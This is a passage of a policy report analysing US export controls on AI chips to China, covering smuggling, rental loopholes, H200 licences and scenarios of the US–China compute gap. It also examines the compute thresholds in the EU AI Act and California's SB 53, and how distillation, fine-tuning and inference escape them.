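Limits on each chip also matter less to a buyer who can afford more chips. IFP estimated that a training cluster built from the B30A, the cut-down chip Nvidia wanted to sell to China, would cost only about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance.

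Smugglers ignored the limits, and Epoch AI estimates that they had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Enforcement was slow. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, so companies need a licence to supply them.

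Renting was the biggest legal gap in the controls. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters needed licences to supply the overseas units of Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent chips. According to Downing (2026), Tencent was reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centres under a five-year, $7 billion deal. That works out at about $1.60 per chip per hour. Neither company has said which chips they are.

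Chip limits also do nothing about distillation, since the answers that American models write cross borders freely.

### The rules in December 2026

Case-by-case reviews for the H200 and similar chips began on 15 January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that American buyers have enough chips, arrange third-party testing of the chips in the United States, and take steps to check their customers and anyone using the chips remotely. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the change as a willingness to replace strict exclusion with "managed access".

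*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change in the rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, which matches the step from the H20 to the H200. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that the maximum sales the policy allows would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026, and its inference capacity by even more.

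Deliveries changed little. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports figures that a House committee released in November. Companies asked to send China more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. But in July a Commerce official testified that "very few" chips had shipped, and several large Chinese internet companies have since received only about 10,000 each.

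Beijing was partly responsible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November, after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Together they would have the processing power of about 20,000 B300s, an eighth of what IFP expected China to make for itself in 2026.

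The newest rule covers renting. BIS (2026) announced it in November as a way to stop companies using data centres in other countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a combined TPP of 12 million.
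- Data centres that share work across a network count as one.
- A data centre that was already providing that much has 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

The limit, a combined TPP of 12 million, equals about 760 H200s or roughly 200 B300s. A lab held to that limit would have needed about five months for DeepSeek-V3's 57-day training run. If Tencent's 100,000 Oracle chips are as powerful as H200s, that deal is more than 130 times the limit. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Tencent also plans to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300s in Indonesia from the British company Nscale, about 30 times the limit. Nscale faces a review under the rule.

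The rule counts total computing power regardless of each chip's quality, so it fits the workforce claim better than the older limits did. It still appears to allow a company to rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training a large model but workable for serving customers, since separate copies of a model don't have to exchange data. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold.

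### Controls on models

The US government has also tried to control exports of the models themselves. A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of some models' weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights.

The only control on models that took effect was the narrower block on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

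The department lifted the requirement on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

This control depended on what the models could do, regardless of how much compute had gone into them. It targeted the danger more directly than a limit on chips does, but it cut off friendly countries along with hostile ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise small and middle-sized countries to protect themselves partly by using open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese. A second directive like this could therefore push America's allies towards Chinese AI.

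| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 and similar chips to China | Case-by-case licences since January; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad | Licence needed above 12 million TPP since 19 November |
| Advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion | Licence needed since 19 November, with an exception for American companies |
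| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Licence requirement lifted on 30 June |
| Model weights in general | Category removed on 19 November |

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's December 2026 note estimates where these rules could lead by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting and smuggling and cancel the H200 licences.

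| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 compute gap of 6:1, and by the earlier conversion a doubling adds 3.6 to 7.2 months to China's lag. By 2030 the effect depends on how fast Chinese factories increase their output. If output grows slowly, strict enforcement makes the gap 17:1 instead of 5:1, which adds 6 to 13 months. If it grows fast, strict enforcement makes the gap 5:1 instead of 3:1, which adds only about 3 to 5 months. These conversions are rough because national compute totals predict the lag between labs poorly, but they suggest that strict controls delay China by months, and that the length of the delay depends partly on the Chinese government's decisions.

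Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will probably produce something between the two scenarios, while Beijing keeps building its own chip industry. It also argues that Washington has to prevent smuggling and unregulated renting under either policy. A deal to sell or rent China a fixed amount of compute would have little effect if Chinese companies can get more outside it.

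### Whether controls hold China back or speed up its chipmaking

Tencent's leaders, like those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, have complained publicly of a shortage of advanced chips, according to Feith. Black-market prices also suggest a shortage. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million by early November. Buyers would not pay that much if Chinese chips were a good substitute. The article also reports that Nvidia had begun to limit how much its overseas cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers.

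The most specific evidence concerns two Chinese labs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the labs' plans, who said in late November that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new rule on renting could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

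But Zhipu's model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to one of the sources. A chip rule didn't cause that delay. A week after the rule on renting began, its effects were still forecasts, and both labs might find ways around it or get licences.

Moonshot's forecast would matter, though. A lab's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Even if each new model were as close to the American ones at release as before, Moonshot would trail by about three more months on average, and by six more just before a release.

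Other critics share Huang's view that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls have bought time, but argues that they have also pushed Chinese companies to make progress that depends less on the number of chips. Zhipu may be an example. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, a new design that lets it match models three or four times its size.

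Chinese chipmakers' growing share of their home market doesn't mean that China is catching up in total output, because they can sell all their chips at home and still leave Chinese labs short. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Huawei's computing power in 2027 at 2 per cent of Nvidia's, the same figure Anthropic gives. Even that figure rests on generous assumptions, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027.

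Suppose the critics are right that strict controls make China's chip output grow fast and that a transactional policy would keep it slow. Rhodium's figures then imply a gap of 5 to 1 in 2030 under either policy, and a wider gap in 2027 under strict controls than under a transactional policy. The critics would be right about the years after 2030, because China would have an industry that Washington couldn't restrict. But if Beijing pushes its chipmakers just as hard under both policies, strict controls leave a wider gap throughout. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it would.

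### Weapons that need little compute

Even a control that widens the gap may not stop the harm officials cite to justify it. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* that Washington never defined what it meant by turning AI into a weapon. Compute was easy to count, so limiting it became the goal.

Their main examples are small systems. Ukraine's army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. Ukraine's models run on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers with about a fourteenth of an H200's power. In China, researchers built a set of images called Zhousidun to train a model that finds the radar and missile parts of American and allied destroyers. No plausible limit on data-centre chips would prevent either kind of system.

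Gupta and Reddie also think the missing definition makes the rules unstable. When the Commerce Department dropped the January 2025 rule, it cited the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy, but did not say which weapons would become easier to build. The H200 sales followed, with the government taking a share of the revenue. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a similar complaint from critics of broad controls, who say the security gains are neither clearly defined nor measurable.

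They propose defining weaponisation by intent or by what a system can do now, which they would test with regularly updated benchmarks covering data and algorithms as well as compute. The definition is broad, since it includes anything that gives one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict. That could cover translation software or a good logistics program. Officials would also have to test a system before they could act on it, whereas a customs officer can check a chip at the border.

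These examples show that chip limits miss a whole class of weapons, but the limits may still be useful. Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from a general model, not a small specialised one, and a country with more chips can run more copies of such a model. Chip controls therefore make more sense for limiting large-scale hacking and automated research than for keeping AI out of drones, though some officials cite drones to justify them.

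### Buying time and making a deal

The months gained through export controls help safety only if American companies use them for safety work, and no current chip rule requires that. Rhodium points out that Anthropic and its allies see their belief in pacing as an argument for the strictest controls.

Controls may also make Beijing less willing to agree to slow down, since its commerce ministry already took Amodei's September essay as a bid for American hegemony. But the effect isn't automatic. BIS issued the rule on renting days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead.

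In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) propose using export controls to get an agreement that slows AI development in both countries. They argue that China will never accept such a deal if it leaves China permanently in second place. Washington should therefore be ready to throttle China's AI development, they argue, and should use that threat to win the deal.

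This differs from Amodei's plan, which seeks coordination with China while keeping export controls in place. His plan would require China to agree to stay behind, which Beijing won't accept if Goldstein and Salib are right. But a deal that ends the controls would give up some of the American lead, which protects the United States if China cheats.

Rhodium's scenarios give a rough idea of how much leverage the threat provides. If China's chip output grows slowly, the 2030 gap is 17 to 1 under a strict policy and 5 to 1 under a transactional one, a large difference to bargain over. If output grows fast, the gap is 5 to 1 under a strict policy and 3 to 1 under a transactional one. Chinese leaders will judge the threat by their own forecast, and if they are confident that their factories will expand quickly, they may prefer to wait. The offer is therefore probably worth more now than in a few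 years.

Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would keep its side of an agreement. Since January 2025 the United States has announced a worldwide licensing system and abandoned it, blocked the H20 and allowed it again, and approved H200 sales that have now stopped. That record gives Beijing reason to believe a threat of new controls, but not a promise to refrain from them.

Washington would keep more control under a deal if it let China rent computing power from American cloud companies instead of buying chips. China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer. The company can also see how much computing power the customer uses, which would help to check whether a Chinese lab was keeping to an agreed limit. Moonshot's dependence on overseas data centres suggests that Chinese labs would value this access. But they would have to do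 their most sensitive research on a rival's machines, and the Chinese government might not let them.

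## Safety laws that use training compute as their trigger

Export controls limit how much compute a country can get. Some safety laws apply a similar belief to individual models. Lawmakers reasoned that models trained with more compute are more capable and therefore riskier, so they set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which developers take on extra duties.

### The European and American lines

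Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and they class it as posing "systemic risk". Lawmakers described training compute in the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

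The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and border control to December 2027 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The amendments did not change the compute threshold, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page still lists as 10²⁵. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating it, although observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

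California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts the heaviest duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety plan, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million. Developers that cross only the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

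The federal government had used the same figure in Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, report how they secured the weights, and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The case for counting FLOP

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds, arguing that a regulator needs a measure that works before a model exists. A developer has to reserve its chips in advance, so it can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

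The arithmetic leaves little to argue about. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved

DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip hours come to about 10¹⁰ chip seconds. The Commission's own examples use a peak of 989 × 10¹² operations a second for an H100, which the H800 matches, and assume that chips reach half their peak. So:

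10¹⁰ × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is half the European line. The Commission accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent.

A compute threshold also exempts small developers. At DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour, a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $11 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $110 million. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model, though the cost of a run falls as chips improve.

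Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies could check a customer's compute figure without learning its trade secrets, but governments haven't set this up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent way to verify them. Cloud companies also couldn't check the figure of a lab that trains on its own chips.

### What the count misses

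In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published an influential criticism of compute thresholds, calling them shortsighted. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always bring more risk, and that some of a model's abilities come from how people use it after training.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, and want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Their reply answers the complaint about crudeness well, but does little to address the possibility that a dangerous model could stay below the threshold and never be examined.

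Distillation is one way for that to happen. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute that generated any private synthetic data it trained on, including answers it threw away. It need not count the compute that trained the teacher model. Suppose a lab collects 100 billion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax, from a model with 800 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes about a third of the computing needed to train on one, or two FLOP per parameter:

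2 × 800 billion × 100 billion = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This adds less than 2 per cent of the European threshold to the student's total, far less than the compute that distillation can save.

European and Californian regulators both count a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total, but a small amount of this work can add a lot of ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, while fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the pretraining compute and at most about 14 per cent. A model pretrained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay under the European threshold even after 14 per cent more, but at the low end of those estimates it could perform like a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

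Those cost figures date from 2024, before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, so later training now probably adds more to the count. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, but the switch to reasoning models brought a large gain within months.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold exempts thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary work, but also anyone who uses little compute to make a model better at hacking.

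Even heavy inference adds nothing to a model's training compute count. In Ansari's illustrative example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model had to answer in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if it could reason at length or try many times. The danger from a given model therefore depends partly on how much inference its user can pay for, which the developer doesn't know when it fills in its notification.

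### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Using the estimates from Epoch AI, which calls its figure for o1 speculative, the two models compare with the thresholds like this:

| Threshold | R1: 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | o1: perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, 10²⁵ | Below, at 40 per cent of the line | Above, at four times the line |
| California, 10²⁶ | Below, at 4 per cent of the line | Below, at 40 per cent of the line |

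Although o1 and R1 are similar models, o1 falls above the European threshold and R1 below it, while both fall below the Californian one. They would be on the same side of the European threshold only if Epoch AI's figure for R1 were at least 2.5 times too low or its guess for o1 at least four times too high. This comparison only applies the thresholds and doesn't show how regulators have treated either model. Both came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act.

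DeepSeek's R1, the model below the compute threshold, is arguably the one that needed more scrutiny. In CAISI's tests, an updated R1 was far easier to jailbreak than American models, and DeepSeek can't withdraw R1 because it published the weights. The EU AI Act also exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the ordinary paperwork unless regulators class the model as a systemic risk.

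Compute thresholds also place more duties on the country with more compute. If Chinese labs get similar results from smaller training runs, American labs will have to file notices and run tests more often for models of the same ability. An American company could fairly call this unequal. But Alexander estimates that testing and disclosure cost very little, so the inequality probably harms safety more than it harms the American lead.

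### Which way to move the line

European governments mostly want to raise the training-compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it tenfold, to 10²⁶, which would treat o1 and R1 alike because it would cover neither. If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the new threshold would also be out of date in about 20 months.

Heim and Koessler point out that there are reasons to move a threshold in either direction. It depends on what the law is trying to catch. Suppose lawmakers set the line correctly at 10²⁵ when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Two years later:

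- **To keep catching the most advanced models**, the line would have to follow the growth in training compute, about fourfold a year. It would rise to 16 × 10²⁵, or 1.6 × 10²⁶.
- **To keep catching a fixed ability**, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, it would have to follow algorithmic efficiency. If that triples each year, the line would fall to 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

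After two years, a threshold raised to track the most advanced models would be almost 150 times as high as one lowered to keep covering models of the same ability. The EU's legal definition refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level of ability to change over time, which favours raising the threshold. But a model doesn't become harmless because better ones exist, and R1 would have easily crossed the lowered threshold. A fixed threshold would not serve either aim for long.

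### Repairs and what they cost

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute shouldn't directly determine high-stakes decisions. The Act already takes this approach in part. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the leading models.

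The Commission could have designated R1, but only after someone noticed the model and gathered the evidence. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Tens of models are expected to exceed the compute threshold, which leaves perhaps one official per model before anyone checks the models below it. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, but it would stretch the staff further and bring in smaller companies.

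LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists regulating large developers instead of single models among the alternatives suggested for Europe. A company's duties would cover everything it builds, including distilled models and systems it uses only internally. California has done this in part. Its $500 million test applies to the company, but the safety plan the company must publish covers only its models above 10²⁶. SB 53 protects whistleblowers more broadly. Safety staff at a company that has crossed the compute line can report a catastrophic danger from any of its general models, including small ones.

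A company-wide rule would cover o1 if OpenAI qualified as a large developer. It might not cover DeepSeek, depending on the size test, and would almost certainly not cover a group that fine-tunes a published model. It would also add paperwork for harmless products. Revenue is a particularly awkward size test for AI companies because a new lab can raise billions before it sells anything. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law.

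Laws could trigger duties by tested capability instead of compute. This option comes closest to what lawmakers care about, and it would treat R1 and o1 alike if they did equally well on the relevant tests. The EU already works this way in principle, since compute only creates a presumption about capability, but there is no agreed set of tests. In February 2026 the Commission put the criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

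Testing a model takes staff and time, and a developer can do it only once the weights exist. By then a spy can steal them, so the duty to protect them has to start earlier. Test results can also become outdated, because better prompting or tools may later bring out abilities that the testers missed. And a developer that tests its own models has a reason not to be thorough.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model. The law directs officials to consider whether developers can tell in advance whether they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three, so it is likely to remain part of the definition even if officials add capability tests.

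A combined rule could use compute to trigger security and notification requirements before training, then add or remove duties based on test results. It would still need a way to find models trained with too little compute to trigger the first step, such as routine testing of every widely used model. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a trigger, but that number exists only after release, and nobody has a reliable count for open-weight models.

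None of these changes would limit what someone does with a large inference budget. Ansari proposes putting duties on the companies that run models as well as those that train them, and finds that working technology already exists for 15 of 20 possible measures, which include monitoring and restricting use. These measures mostly work when the company running the model cooperates. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy more than counting the chips in a training run does, and it doesn't work on models that people run from downloaded weights on private hardware.
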